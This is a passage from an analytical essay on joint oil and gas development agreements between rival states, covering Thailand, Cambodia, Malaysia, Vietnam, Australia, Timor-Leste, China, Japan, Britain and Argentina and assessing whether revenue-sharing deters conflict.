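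The 2025 fighting between Thailand and Cambodia was over land, so it does not show that the lack of a joint gas zone led to war, or that sharing gas kept Thailand at peace with Malaysia. A zone would not have settled who owned the disputed stretches of the border, and losing some gas revenue might not have stopped a government willing to accept that many casualties.

Functionalists could reply that by 2025, two decades of shared income from a zone would have given officials and companies on both sides a reason to avoid a war. The prospect of $300 billion in oil and gas did not prevent the fighting, but after 24 years without progress, perhaps neither cabinet took it very seriously. Nobody can say whether a producing zone would have restrained them more.

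There is better evidence that the conflict damaged the agreement. The Jakarta Post's *Thailand scraps agreement with Cambodia on joint energy exploration* (2026) reports that the long-expected cancellation followed the two rounds of fighting. Anutin denied a connection. The Thai government's *Cabinet Approves Termination of the 2001 MOU between Thailand and Cambodia* (2026) gives his explanation that the memorandum had achieved nothing in 25 years. Both explanations may be partly right, since Thailand lost little by cancelling a memorandum that had made no progress, and the fighting made cancelling it popular. This agrees with Xue's finding that projects fail when relations get worse, though relations worsened much more here than in the case she recorded.

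Thailand would lose far more by ending its zone with Malaysia. It would give up revenue and a gas supply, and it would have to deal with companies that hold long contracts. This suggests that zones become harder to abandon once they produce gas. However, Malaysia and Thailand have not fought on land since they created the zone, so it has never faced a comparable test.

Malaysia and Thailand had good relations before they created their zone. Both were founding members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members had agreed not to settle disputes by force. Mahathir Mohamad, the Malaysian prime minister who oversaw much of the negotiation, recalled that the two countries had also worked together against an insurgency. When their companies found gas in the overlap, both governments suspended drilling instead of sending patrols. They were probably able to create a zone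 because they were already unlikely to fight.

Goodwill cannot fully explain the contrast, since Thailand and Cambodia were on good enough terms to sign an agreement in 2001. Nobody knows what would have happened if they had been free to develop the south without settling the north. They might have had gas by 2025, and so something to lose by fighting. But the Malaysian zone took 26 years to produce gas, and at that pace a zone agreed in 2001 would not have produced any before the fighting started.

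The Cambodian memorandum was in force throughout 2025. Meierding's measure counts only incidents over petroleum, so it would show none under the memorandum, even though Thailand and Cambodia fought on land that year.

### The quicker deal between Malaysia and Vietnam

Another Malaysian agreement in the same waters helps to distinguish between these explanations. In 1991 a company working for Malaysia found gas in an area that Vietnam also claimed. According to Davenport and colleagues, Vietnam's protest led to negotiations. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1992, and oil production began in 1997.

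That was five years from signature to production, compared with 26 for Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia and Vietnam saved time by leaving the work to their national oil companies instead of creating a joint authority. Petronas handled exploration and production and paid Petrovietnam a share of the revenue. Vietnam accepted this because its own company lacked the expertise and the country did not yet have much petroleum law to defend. The area was also much smaller, at about 2,000 square kilometres or less. Thailand's negotiations with Malaysia were therefore long more because of the design they chose and old concessions than because sharing requires long negotiations.

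The order of events fits the drainage account fairly well. One side drilled alone, the other objected, and an agreement removed the cause of the objection before anyone used force. But Vietnam was also trying to join ASEAN at the time and wanted Malaysia's goodwill, so it had a strong reason to avoid a confrontation even without an agreement.

Davenport and colleagues believe that the arrangement then improved relations, and they cite a joint submission that Malaysia and Vietnam made in 2009 to the UN commission that reviews claims to the outer continental shelf. The submission is some of the better evidence for the functionalist view because it dealt with a different and more contentious area, in the South China Sea. Still, it came 17 years after the agreement, and by then the two countries had been partners in ASEAN for well over a decade.

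Malaysia and Vietnam shared petroleum in the gulf even though they both claimed, and still claim, some of the same Spratly Islands. A joint zone can therefore survive an unresolved territorial dispute elsewhere. But when Thailand and Cambodia's dispute over their land border turned violent, their memorandum gave them no income to protect.

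## The Timor Sea: sharing between unequal partners, 1989 to 2026

Malaysia and Thailand have always divided their gas equally, but Australia has shared the Timor Sea on less even terms, first with Indonesia and then with Timor-Leste (also known as East Timor), which has about one five-hundredth of Australia's land area. The governments made three sharing agreements before Australia and Timor-Leste fixed a boundary in 2018. Australia and Timor-Leste were never likely to go to war, so their history is poor evidence about whether sharing deters force, but better evidence about whether a deal between very unequal partners can last.

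| Agreement | How the partners split petroleum revenue | Boundary | What ended the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, Australia and Indonesia | 50:50 in a central zone; each paid the other 10% from its own outer zone | Left open | Indonesia gave up East Timor in 1999 |
| 2002, Australia and Timor-Leste | 90:10 in Timor-Leste's favour in the same central zone; about 18:82 in Australia's favour for the Greater Sunrise field | Left open | The 2018 treaty replaced it |
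| 2006, Australia and Timor-Leste | 50:50 for Greater Sunrise | Frozen | Timor-Leste ended it in 2017 |
| 2018, Australia and Timor-Leste | 70:30 or 80:20 in Timor-Leste's favour for Greater Sunrise | Fixed | Nothing so far |

### The 1989 treaty and the occupation

The fullest account of the dispute is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission between Timor-Leste and Australia* (2018). Timor and Australia are about 243 nautical miles apart at their closest, so their 200-mile claims overlap. Near Timor the sea floor drops into the Timor Trough, which averages 2,840 metres deep. In 1972 Australia and Indonesia agreed on a seabed boundary along the southern edge of this trough, much nearer to Indonesia than a median line would have been. The boundary had a gap because the eastern half of Timor was then a Portuguese colony, and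 Portugal and Australia never began formal talks.

The Timorese declared independence in November 1975, and Indonesian forces occupied the territory soon afterwards. At least 100,000 Timorese died during the occupation, which lasted until 1999. Australia had to deal with Indonesia to close the gap because Indonesia now controlled the opposite coast. In December 1978 Australia's foreign minister announced that the start of boundary talks would signify legal recognition of Indonesian rule, so Indonesia gained that recognition before the two governments had divided any oil.

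Australia and Indonesia negotiated for ten years without agreeing on a boundary. In the Timor Gap Treaty of December 1989, they instead divided the disputed seabed into three zones. A joint authority controlled petroleum in the central zone, and the two governments split the revenue equally. Each government had sole control of one outer zone but paid the other government 10 percent of the revenue from it.

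Australia and Indonesia did not fight over the gas, so a study that counts incidents between signatories would record a peaceful zone. But the East Timorese, whose coast gave Indonesia its claim, had no part in the treaty and were fighting a guerrilla war against Indonesia. Joint development helped Indonesia profit from territory it had taken by force.

The treaty depended on Indonesia's hold on East Timor. In August 1999 the Timorese voted for independence, and widespread violence followed. Australia organized and led the international force sent to stop it. Indonesia renounced its claim to the territory in October, and the treaty stopped applying between Indonesia and Australia.

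### Ninety percent of one area and eighteen percent of one field

The United Nations administration that governed East Timor until independence agreed with Australia in February 2000 to keep the terms of the 1989 treaty for the time being, with East Timor taking Indonesia's place. In July 2001 the two sides kept the central zone but changed the split from 50:50 to 90:10 in East Timor's favour. Australia and Timor-Leste put these terms into the Timor Sea Treaty, which they signed on 20 May 2002, the day Timor-Leste became independent. The treaty was to apply until they fixed a permanent boundary.

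Most of the money came from one field, Bayu-Undan. Companies found it in 1995 and began selling condensate, a light oil that comes up with gas, in 2004. In 2006 they finished a 500-kilometre pipeline to a new plant in Darwin, in northern Australia, that cools the gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export by ship. By early 2017 Bayu-Undan had produced about $23.5 billion for Timor-Leste and $2.4 billion for Australia in upstream revenue, which is what governments earn from extracting the petroleum, before anyone pipes or processes it.

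Timor-Leste therefore received about $1.8 billion a year, roughly five times what either government earns from the zone between Malaysia and Thailand. It put the money into a national Petroleum Fund, which supplied 82 percent of the government's budget in 2016. Australia got most of the benefits from the pipeline and plant, such as jobs and local business. Counting those benefits, the split was less favourable to Timor-Leste than 90:10, but the two governments disagreed about how much they were worth, so the size of the difference is unknown.

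Australia and Timor-Leste treated the largest known field, Greater Sunrise, differently. It consists of two neighbouring gas fields, Sunrise and Troubadour, discovered in 1974. In an annex to the 2002 treaty, the two governments agreed to run them as a single unit, on the basis that 20.1 percent of the petroleum was inside the joint area and 79.9 percent was on Australia's side. Timor-Leste would get 90 percent of the first part and none of the second, or about 18 percent of the total. A further agreement in 2003 set out the details and included a without-prejudice clause, because Timor-Leste also claimed seabed outside the joint area.

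The headline share in a joint development agreement can be misleading. Timor-Leste had 90 percent of the revenue from the joint area, but Australia and Indonesia had drawn its boundaries in 1989, and most of Greater Sunrise fell outside them. Australia also authorized work on Laminaria, Corallina and Buffalo, three smaller fields just west of the area.

### The 2006 treaty and the bugging

Australia and Timor-Leste began talks on a permanent boundary in November 2003 and met again in April 2004. The talks then turned from the boundary to money. In January 2006 the governments signed the Treaty on Certain Maritime Arrangements in the Timor Sea, which raised Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise revenue from 18 to 50 percent. In exchange, Timor-Leste accepted a moratorium on settling the boundary. The new treaty also extended the 2002 treaty to 2057, 50 years after the new treaty took effect.

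Australian spies planted listening devices near the Timorese prime minister's office during negotiations over the oil and gas, according to Macao News' *Australia and Timor-Leste announce progress on gas fields*. The article dates the espionage to nearly three decades after 1975, which fits the timing of the talks that led to the 2006 treaty.

Bargaining theory suggests that such spying can win the listener a larger share. In the first bargaining example, each side would accept anything above 40 out of 100, so a negotiator who has overheard the other side's instructions can offer 41 and keep 59. The talks are also less likely to collapse, because the negotiator knows which offers the other side will refuse. But once the victim finds out, it has a good reason to reopen the deal.

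Nobody can say how much the bugging changed the terms. An even split was much better than 18 percent, so Timor-Leste gained from the treaty. But it gave up the chance to press for a boundary, and when it later got one, its share of the field rose to at least 70 percent.

The freeze probably weakened the treaty even without the spying. In the bargaining account, states can share revenue and leave title unsettled as long as both still value their claims. But companies might have emptied the fields by 2057, and a claim to seabed is worth much less once the gas is gone. The 2006 treaty therefore reduced the value of the claim that was supposed to keep Timor-Leste in the arrangement.

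In April 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration over how the governments had made the 2006 treaty and whether it was valid. That December it took Australia to the International Court of Justice for seizing documents from the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's legal advisers. Timor-Leste said the documents included correspondence about the arbitration. The court ordered provisional measures in March 2014. A year later Australia offered to return the documents, and Timor-Leste then dropped the case.

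In September 2015, while its first arbitration against Australia was still pending, Timor-Leste started a second over whether Australia had sole jurisdiction over the pipeline to Darwin, even where it ran through the joint area. By then Bayu-Undan had been producing revenue for 11 years.

### How the conciliators got an agreement

Timor-Leste could not take the boundary itself to court, because Australia had excluded boundary disputes from the binding procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Australia was one of nine states that had proposed this exemption in 1974, while governments were drafting the convention. States that objected to an exemption eventually accepted a compromise under which a state that opts out may still have to take part in conciliation. Timor-Leste started conciliation against Australia on 11 April 2016. It was the first state to use the procedure, and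 Cambodia has since begun conciliation against Thailand.

Each government chose two conciliators, and Peter Taksøe-Jensen, a Danish ambassador, chaired the commission. The commission could propose terms but not impose them. If the governments failed to agree, it would send its conclusions on the facts and the law to the UN Secretary-General, so a government that refused to compromise risked having five independent experts reject its legal case.

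Australia first argued that the commission had no power to hear the dispute. The commission held a separate hearing on that objection and ruled against Australia in September 2016. This was the only binding decision it could make. The conciliators believe that Australia would never have reached an agreement if they had put off dealing with its objections.

In October the commission proposed a package of concessions to resolve existing disputes. Timor-Leste would end the 2006 treaty and drop both arbitrations. Australia would accept Timor-Leste's right to end the treaty, and would withdraw an area that Timor-Leste claimed from a new round of exploration permits. Both would commit to negotiating a permanent boundary and would keep the 2002 treaty in force so that companies did not lose their rights in the meantime.

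The order of these steps reduced the risk for Timor-Leste. It first agreed only to suspend the arbitrations, so it could have resumed them if Australia had refused to negotiate. In December 2016 Australia confirmed in writing that it would negotiate a boundary, and in January 2017 Timor-Leste withdrew its claims. The 2006 treaty ended that April.

The commission met the two delegations separately for most of the talks and kept no formal record. Neither side could later use the other's statements from the talks in court, so each could explore a compromise without weakening its legal position. The protection was similar to that of a without-prejudice clause, but it covered the negotiation instead of the finished agreement.

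In December 2016 each government submitted up to 30 pages on where the boundary should run. By March the conciliators had decided that more legal debate would only harden the two sides' positions. They told each side which of its arguments they found unconvincing, then presented a possible settlement with a sketch map. In the east, the seabed boundary on the map ran through Greater Sunrise, and the commission suggested that the two countries share the field wherever the exact line fell.

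The Australian delegation's instructions might not have allowed it to negotiate on this basis, so in May Taksøe-Jensen went to Canberra to see the foreign minister and the attorney-general. On 1 June Australia told the commission that its delegation could proceed. Timor-Leste agreed to discuss how to run a shared field while keeping its position on the boundary. The commission began with the points neither side disputed, although it considered their positions on the eastern boundary "irreconcilable and deeply held on both sides".

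In July Australia indicated several areas where it could be flexible. Taksøe-Jensen and another conciliator, Abdul Koroma, then flew to Dili, the Timorese capital, and met the chief negotiator, the president, the prime minister and other senior politicians, who described a package they could accept. The commission passed this on to Australia. On 30 August 2017, in Copenhagen, the commission circulated a proposal that both governments approved within days.

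The conciliators wrote this history themselves and had reason to credit their own methods. Outsiders were also impressed, and Bankes judged the process exceptionally successful in *When Crocodiles and Kangaroos Dance Together, Anything is Possible*. But the Permanent Court of Arbitration's report states that Australia had come to see the proceedings as a chance to put its relationship with Timor-Leste on a new footing. Conciliation may work well when governments already want to settle but achieve little otherwise.

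### What the 2018 treaty gives each side

The two governments signed the treaty in New York on 6 March 2018. The full text accompanies the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Timor-Leste and Australia sign new Maritime Boundaries Treaty* (2018). The southern part of the boundary roughly follows the median line, as Timor-Leste wanted. The eastern part crosses Greater Sunrise at a point that roughly matches the division of the field's revenue. Timor-Leste receives all future upstream revenue from Bayu-Undan.

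Parts of the eastern and western boundaries are provisional. They can move outwards if Timor-Leste and Indonesia agree on where their own seabed boundary ends, but only after nearby fields have run out. This prevents a later deal with Indonesia from disrupting a producing field.

Greater Sunrise is therefore no longer a joint development zone in the narrow sense, because the two states have settled who owns the seabed. They exercise their rights over the field jointly while it lasts, and each will control its own side of the boundary when the arrangement ends.

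The split of upstream revenue depends on where the gas comes ashore. Timor-Leste gets 70 percent if a pipeline takes the gas to its coast and 80 percent if one takes it to Australia. Each country therefore gets a larger share if the other gets the processing plant.

Suppose Greater Sunrise generates $10 billion in upstream revenue over its life. The treaty defines upstream revenue as the two states' shares of the petroleum, plus taxes on activity up to the point where the gas enters the pipeline.

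| Terms for Greater Sunrise | Timor-Leste | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 treaty | $1.81 billion | $8.19 billion |
| 2006 treaty | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 2018 treaty, pipeline to Darwin | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 2018 treaty, pipeline to Timor-Leste | $7 billion | $3 billion |

If upstream revenue is the same either way, Timor-Leste gives up $1 billion by bringing the gas to its own shore. It gains overall only if the plant's value to the country, minus what the government spends on it, is more than $1 billion.

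But upstream revenue may not be the same under both options. A pipeline to Timor-Leste would have to cross the Timor Trough, and the country has no LNG plant. If the project costs more, its owners can pay less for gas at the start of the pipeline. Suppose this reduces upstream revenue to $7 billion. Timor-Leste would then get $4.9 billion instead of $8 billion from the Darwin option, so its new plant would need to bring in more than $3.1 billion for the country to be better off. Australia would get $2.1 billion, slightly more than its $2 billion from the Darwin option, but it would lose the business at the Darwin plant.

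A Timorese agency manages the field from day to day. Major decisions, including approval of the development plan and the pipeline, go to a board with two Timorese members and one Australian. The board decides by consensus, so the Australian member can object to a proposal that both Timorese members support. If the board cannot agree, the agency or the company developing the field may take the matter to a committee with one member from each country and an independent chair. The committee can decide by majority, so Australia can delay a project but cannot be sure of blocking it.

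Under the treaty, neither state can withdraw on its own or claim compensation for petroleum that the other has already taken. The settlement also does not prejudice either side's legal position, so even with a final boundary, each government could tell its public that it had compromised without admitting that its claim was wrong.

### Greater Sunrise after the treaty

The governments hoped to choose a site for the plant by 15 December 2017. They missed that deadline, and the commission brought in an independent expert to compare the options. The conciliators resolved the decades-old boundary dispute but not the plant's location, which was still undecided when the governments signed the treaty. The treaty therefore includes both percentages.

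Timor-Leste then continued the argument with Woodside, the Australian company that operated the project and preferred Darwin. ConocoPhillips and Shell sold their stakes in 2018, and TIMOR GAP, Timor-Leste's state oil company, came to hold 56.56 percent of the venture. In November 2025 Timor-Leste and Woodside agreed to study a plant on the Timorese coast that would produce about 5 million tonnes of LNG a year, as the Government of Timor-Leste's *New Era of Cooperation Dawns for Greater Sunrise* (2025) announced. They thought the plant could start producing between 2032 and 2035.

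Australia also began to support the Timorese plan. On a visit in January 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the Timorese parliament that some past actions of Australian governments had been unworthy of the two countries' friendship. Australia acknowledged Timor-Leste's commitment to processing the gas onshore but promised support only if the project was commercially viable.

Australia also offered to put part of its revenue share into an infrastructure fund for Timor-Leste, which Albanese and Gusmão described in *Joint statement*. Macao News puts the contribution at 10 percent of any revenue from the project. If this means 10 percent of all upstream revenue, Australia would contribute $1 billion in the $10 billion example, and its share under the Timorese option would fall from 30 to 20 percent. If it means 10 percent of Australia's own revenue, the contribution would be only $300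 million. The leaders expected the fund to receive billions of dollars, which fits the first reading better. Under the second, even a $2 billion contribution would require about $67 billion in upstream revenue.

In August 2026 the parties agreed on the main principles of a new production sharing contract and tax terms. The following month they finished technical talks on these and on a petroleum mining code, according to RTP's *Petrolífera australiana Woodside acorda vender participação no Greater Sunrise à Timor GAP*. The published accounts omit the tax rates, so it is hard to judge how profitable the project would be under these terms. The governments are expected to sign the documents in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Президент Тимору-Лешті заявив про підписання угод щодо Greater Sunrise*, which summarizes an Australian broadcast report.

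On 27 October 2026 Woodside agreed to sell its entire 33.44 percent stake in the venture to TIMOR GAP for up to $200 million (OE Digital, 2026). TIMOR GAP had agreed in September to buy the remaining 10 percent from Osaka Gas, a Japanese company. If both sales go through, TIMOR GAP will own the whole venture. Woodside expects its sale to close in the first half of 2027.

Most of the price depends on whether the project goes ahead. TIMOR GAP will pay $13.71 million when the sale closes, $11.29 million after a final decision to invest in the LNG plant, and the other $175 million only if the project ships LNG. ConocoPhillips and Shell received a combined $650 million for their stakes, according to Clark and Tan in *Woodside Exit Sends East Timor Searching for Greater Sunrise Partner*. That was about $11.5 million for each percentage point of the venture. Woodside will get at most $6 million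 per point, including about $400,000 when the sale closes.

The low price suggests that Woodside doubted the project would ever be worth much to it. Its chief executive, Liz Westcott, called Greater Sunrise a high-quality resource but said Woodside could earn more for its shareholders elsewhere. The company had argued for years against the Timorese plant and sold soon after both governments moved towards building it.

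Full ownership will not give Timor-Leste full control, because the joint board still has to approve any development. Mari Alkatiri, a former prime minister who now leads the opposition, made this point while welcoming the purchase, according to Hoje Macau's *Fretilin felicita acordo para compra de parte australiana do Greater Sunrise* (2026). The sale does weaken Australia's position somewhat, however, because a Timorese state company will now be the developer and a Timorese agency will be the regulator, and either can take a deadlock to the committee.

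Timor-Leste also takes on more of the risk. A study leaked in 2022 estimated that developing the field with a Timorese plant would cost $14.1 billion, according to Clark, in *Le Timor oriental prend le contrôle du projet gazier Greater Sunrise*. That is three-quarters of the $18.9 billion the Petroleum Fund held in June 2026. The government is looking for an experienced company to operate the field, and an adviser told Reuters that Middle Eastern and Japanese companies were interested. Clark notes that Australia may worry about a Chinese partner. If it does, the field could become part of a rivalry with China, even though the two governments that share it are friendly.

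Timor-Leste has little time to spare. Bayu-Undan stopped producing in 2025, and the earliest target for gas from Greater Sunrise is now 2034. UA.News reports an International Monetary Fund warning that the Petroleum Fund could run out by 2038 if the government keeps using it to cover deficits and no new revenue arrives. A further delay of four years would push the first gas from Greater Sunrise back to that year.

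Timor-Leste has held out for a plant on its own coast even though it loses far more from delay than Australia does. It could probably do so because revenue from Bayu-Undan funded the government while Greater Sunrise stayed undeveloped. Income from one shared field can therefore make it harder to agree on the next, since the poorer partner has money to live on while it waits. Now that Bayu-Undan is empty, Timor-Leste may be more willing to compromise with the next company it negotiates with.

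### Did unequal sharing last?

The zone does not explain the absence of fighting between Australia and Timor-Leste. Australia had just led the force that protected the Timorese, and it saw a stable neighbour as strongly in its own interest. The simple bargaining model also fails here if it assumes that Australia would lose little by going to war. If Australia would win 98 times out of 100 and its losses from war would equal 10 percent of the prize, it should insist on at least 88 percent. In the joint area it accepted 10 percent. The obvious explanation is that Australia would have lost much more by attacking a poor and friendly neighbour than the gas was worth. When the losses from war are that large, almost any split is better than fighting, and military strength is a poor guide to which split the two sides will choose.

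Bayu-Undan earned a great deal of revenue, while Greater Sunrise has produced nothing in the 52 years since its discovery. The boundary dispute explains part of that delay, but the field has stayed idle in the eight years since the dispute ended. A settled boundary may be necessary before companies invest, but it was not enough here.

Timor-Leste began all three of its legal cases while Bayu-Undan was producing, although functionalists would expect two decades of shared revenue to improve relations. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Australia and Timor-Leste’s Landmark Maritime Boundary Conciliation Process* described the boundary as a serious obstacle in an otherwise very good relationship. Settling it allowed the two countries to cooperate more closely. The Government of Timor-Leste's *Joint Declaration on Establishing a Parseria Foun ba Era Foun* (2026) commits them to work together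 on defence, policing and cyber security, and cites the 2018 treaty as an example of the value of international rules. Relations seem to have improved more because of the boundary settlement and Australia's change of attitude than because the countries shared gas.

Timor-Leste wanted a permanent maritime boundary even though it was already receiving 90 percent of the revenue from the joint area. It told the conciliators that permanent boundaries were part of completing its sovereignty. This supports the assumption in bargaining theory that governments value title separately from income. A larger share might have postponed the demand for a boundary but probably would not have removed it.

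The 90:10 deal lasted from 2002 until the 2018 treaty replaced it, while the even split of Greater Sunrise collapsed after about ten years. Equal shares were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting agreement. The 2002 treaty left Timor-Leste free to seek a boundary, whereas the 2006 treaty suspended the question and was linked to the spying scandal. But Timor-Leste also had more to lose by leaving the 2002 treaty, because revenue under it paid for most of the government, while the 2006 treaty covered a field that had never earned anything. Thailand likewise kept its gas-producing zone but cancelled the memorandum, which had not led to any production.

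Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise rose from 18 to 50 percent and then to 70 or 80 percent, although Australia remained much the stronger country. A weak state can evidently improve its terms if it has legal options and its consent is necessary for development. The concession was easier for Australia because it gave up future revenue from an idle field rather than money it was already receiving. Australia also kept its $2.4 billion from Bayu-Undan, even though the 2018 boundary put that field on Timor-Leste's side.

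## Agreements between strategic rivals

Australia and Timor-Leste were never likely to fight over gas, but some other partners had come much closer to fighting. Britain and Argentina agreed to cooperate on oil near the Falkland Islands (Malvinas) 13 years after they fought a war over the islands. China and Japan agreed to share gas three years after China sent destroyers to a gas field close to the line that Japan treats as the boundary. If sharing petroleum can restrain states that might otherwise use force, the effect should be easiest to see in these cases.

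Both pairs set aside a small area for joint development but never developed it, while companies went ahead with projects outside it. Neither pair fought over the petroleum while its agreement lasted, but both had strong reasons not to fight even without an agreement. Their disputes over islands continued.

### China and Japan

Chinese oil companies moved steadily farther into the East China Sea in the 1980s and 1990s. Meierding recounts that in 2003 they set up a production platform above the Chunxiao gas field, on China's side of the median line between the Chinese and Japanese coasts and less than two kilometres from it. Japan worried that the reservoir ran under the line and that Chinese wells would draw off gas from the Japanese side.

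Japan asked China for data on the field so that it could check. China refused, and Japan launched its own exploration projects. A Chinese submarine entered Japanese waters in November 2004, though the incursion may have been unrelated to the gas. In January 2005, two Chinese destroyers moved into the Chunxiao area.

In the drainage model, the state without a well is the most likely to send ships. In this case, China sent ships even though it already had a platform. It may have wanted to protect the platform or to discourage Japan from drilling a rival well, so a government that drills first may also be the first to display force.

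The two governments had begun talks in October 2004, before either incident. In 2008, after twelve rounds, they announced the Principled Consensus on the East China Sea Issue, which included a small joint development zone in the middle of the sea. Japanese companies could also take part in the Chunxiao field, but under Chinese law, so China would share some of the income without sharing control. The consensus was only a political understanding, and the governments still had to negotiate the detailed rules for licensing, taxing and policing the joint zone.

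China and Japan never finished their talks on carrying out the consensus. In September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, 450 kilometres southwest of the joint zone. China responded by cancelling the second round of talks, although the collision had no bearing on how to divide the gas.

The joint zone has never produced anything, and China went on developing gas on its own side of the median line without Japanese participation. By 2025 Japan counted about 20 Chinese structures there. That year it protested against further ones and again asked China to resume the talks.

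Meierding found no further militarized incidents around the gas fields after the consensus. But the naval deployments she describes took place more than three years before it, when the talks had barely started. If the fields were mostly quiet between 2005 and 2008, the consensus cannot explain that calm, though the negotiations might. Governments have a reason not to wreck talks while they are bargaining, and the governments in this case may have behaved much the same before and after they announced a result.

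Japan also had little to gain from force. Even if the Chinese wells were draining some gas from its side, the loss was probably small compared with the damage from a naval clash. China had reason to be cautious too, because Japan has a defence treaty with the United States.

### What Britain and Argentina signed

Carlos Menem's government, which took office in Argentina in 1989, wanted to repair relations with Britain. The two countries restored diplomatic ties in February 1990 and agreed to set aside the question of who owned the Falkland Islands while they cooperated on other matters, including oil.

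The UK and Argentine governments' *Joint Declaration of 27 September 1995* (1995) opens with a long without-prejudice clause that covers the actions of companies under the declaration as well as those of the two governments.

Britain and Argentina promised to coordinate oil activity in up to six blocks of 3,500 square kilometres each. The first blocks would be in a "Special Area" southwest of the Falklands. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K., Argentina eye S. Atlantic tracts* (1996) put the area at 18,000 square kilometres, roughly half in Falklands waters and half in Argentine waters. Six full blocks would cover 21,000 square kilometres, so the governments evidently expected they might share more seabed later.

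A joint commission with a delegation from each country was to meet at least twice a year. It could encourage joint ventures, propose common standards and try to align the two countries' royalties and taxes. But it could only make recommendations, and both delegations had to agree on them. The declaration has no formula for dividing revenue, no court or arbitrator to settle disagreements, and no fixed term.

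Both governments also promised not to "inhibit or frustrate" petroleum development in the areas the commission dealt with. The commission was responsible for the Special Area, but also for promoting exploration in disputed waters of the South West Atlantic more generally. Britain could therefore argue that Argentina had promised not to obstruct drilling anywhere around the islands, while Argentina could argue that Britain had promised to cooperate everywhere around them and had no right to license any of those waters alone.

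Britain and Argentina made their disagreement public on the day they signed the understanding. Britain announced that the Falkland Islands would open a licensing round in October and said the understanding would reassure the oil industry. Argentina said it did not accept any right to hold one. It planned a law to charge companies working in the disputed waters, and Britain rejected those charges in advance.

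Argentina therefore could not have been surprised when the Falklands government invited bids outside the Special Area two weeks later. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that the joint agreement was key to Argentina letting the bidding round go ahead without interference. *FRONTIER EXPLORATION Falkland Islands leasing reaches the starting gate* (1995), in the industry magazine Offshore, described "unfettered exploration" around the islands as now looking feasible. On this reading, Britain shared a small area partly to avoid interference in a much larger area that it did not share.

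The Falklands agreement and the consensus between China and Japan both left out activity that was already under way or about to begin. In the Falklands, the licensing plan came first, and the wish to protect it helped produce the shared area. China's platform at Chunxiao was in place five years before the consensus with Japan. People who study joint zones sometimes worry that an agreement will push drilling into the waters just outside it, but in these two cases the drilling activity or the plan for it came before the agreement.

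### The shared area stays empty

In December 1996 the two governments agreed to allow surveys of the Special Area from February 1997, after two applicants had asked to carry them out. But parts of the area lay beyond the continental shelf that Britain had formally designated around the islands. In February 1997 the governor of the Falklands therefore proclaimed that Britain would exercise jurisdiction over the seabed of the whole Special Area in order to carry out the declaration.

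The zone was meant to leave both claims untouched, but it led Britain to legislate for seabed it had not previously covered. This was awkward because the two governments had also agreed that the declaration would not extend the disputed areas in any way. Britain could answer that cooperation required this, since someone had to regulate the companies. The without-prejudice clause protected Argentina's legal position, but an Argentine politician could still have called the legislation an expansion.

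Meierding found that no exploration took place in the Special Area in the five years after the governments signed the declaration. In July 2000 the joint commission met in London for the eighth time. It was the first meeting for the delegation of Argentina's new president, Fernando de la Rúa, and parts of his government openly disliked the declaration. MercoPress' *Oil in Troubled Waters. Anglo-Argentine difficulties over 1995 Accord* (2000) reports that three days of talks ended with a five-paragraph statement acknowledging "divergent interpretations" of the declaration. The commission then suspended its meetings.

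Argentina withdrew from the declaration on 27 March 2007. The foreign minister, Jorge Taiana, explained the decision by citing the waters where the declaration required exploration, according to MercoPress (2007). A later commentary in MercoPress (2007), sympathetic to the islanders, replied that the declaration had in effect authorized Britain's actions over oil. Both governments had been able to sign in 1995 because the declaration was ambiguous, and this ambiguity became the reason for ending it.

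Argentina's withdrawal ended little actual cooperation. The British Foreign Office called it a step backwards but conceded that there had not been much joint activity for several years (MercoPress, *Argentina's decision “in no way helps” with its Falklands claims*, 2007).

### Sea Lion

Rockhopper Exploration, a British company, found the Sea Lion oil field in 2010 about 220 kilometres north of the Falkland Islands, far from the Special Area. It holds an estimated 1.7 billion barrels, of which companies expect to recover about 500 million. Navitas Petroleum of Israel now runs the project and owns 65 percent of it, and Rockhopper owns the rest. In December 2025 they decided to invest, and they expect the first oil in early 2028.

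Argentina called the investment decision "unilateral and illegitimate", MercoPress (2025) reported. Argentina also put economic pressure on the companies. A law in force since 2011 restricts companies that take part in oil extraction around the islands. In September 2026 President Javier Milei announced a decree to extend the law to these companies' shareholders, directors and suppliers, according to MercoPress (2026). Milei said companies would have to choose between the islands and a secure business in Argentina.

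On 28 September 2026 Argentina began arbitration against Britain under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. On 13 October it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, to stop the project during the arbitration. The measures it requested included a ban on new drilling, production equipment and licences. The tribunal can issue such emergency orders only until the arbitration panel is in place, according to the Rio Times' *Sea Court Rejects Argentina on Falklands Oil* (2026).

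Argentina had a precedent from 2015, when a chamber of the same tribunal let Ghana continue its existing oil operations but banned new drilling during its dispute with Côte d'Ivoire. Kapogianni, in *Argentina Seeks UNCLOS Ruling on UK-Backed Oil Project off the Falklands*, pointed out that nobody disputed who owned the coasts in that case, only where the maritime boundary ran. Argentina's rights to the seabed depend on who owns the Falklands, which tribunals under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have no power to decide.

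An environmental claim might avoid the question of sovereignty. In April 2026 arbitrators found that Russia had violated its environmental duties around the Kerch Strait bridge. They relied on Russia's control of the bridge and did not decide who owned Crimea. Britain is likewise internationally responsible for the Falklands, and a former operator's plan estimated a 30 percent chance that oil from a blowout would reach Argentine waters after 30 days.

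The tribunal refused Argentina's request on 28 November, by 18 votes to 3. It reasoned that a panel could not rule on the coastal state's rights without first deciding which state that was. It rejected the claims about unilateral action and about the marine environment for the same reason. It also held that the general duty to settle disputes peacefully could not by itself give a panel jurisdiction.

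MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026) reports that the tribunal recorded three British assurances: no drilling before 21 March 2027, no extraction before March 2028, and no further licences while the licensing regime is suspended. The order does not bind the arbitration panel, which may take a different view of its own powers. Argentina plans to ask that panel for new measures. Rockhopper's shares rose 22 percent the next trading day, which suggests investors thought the main danger had passed.

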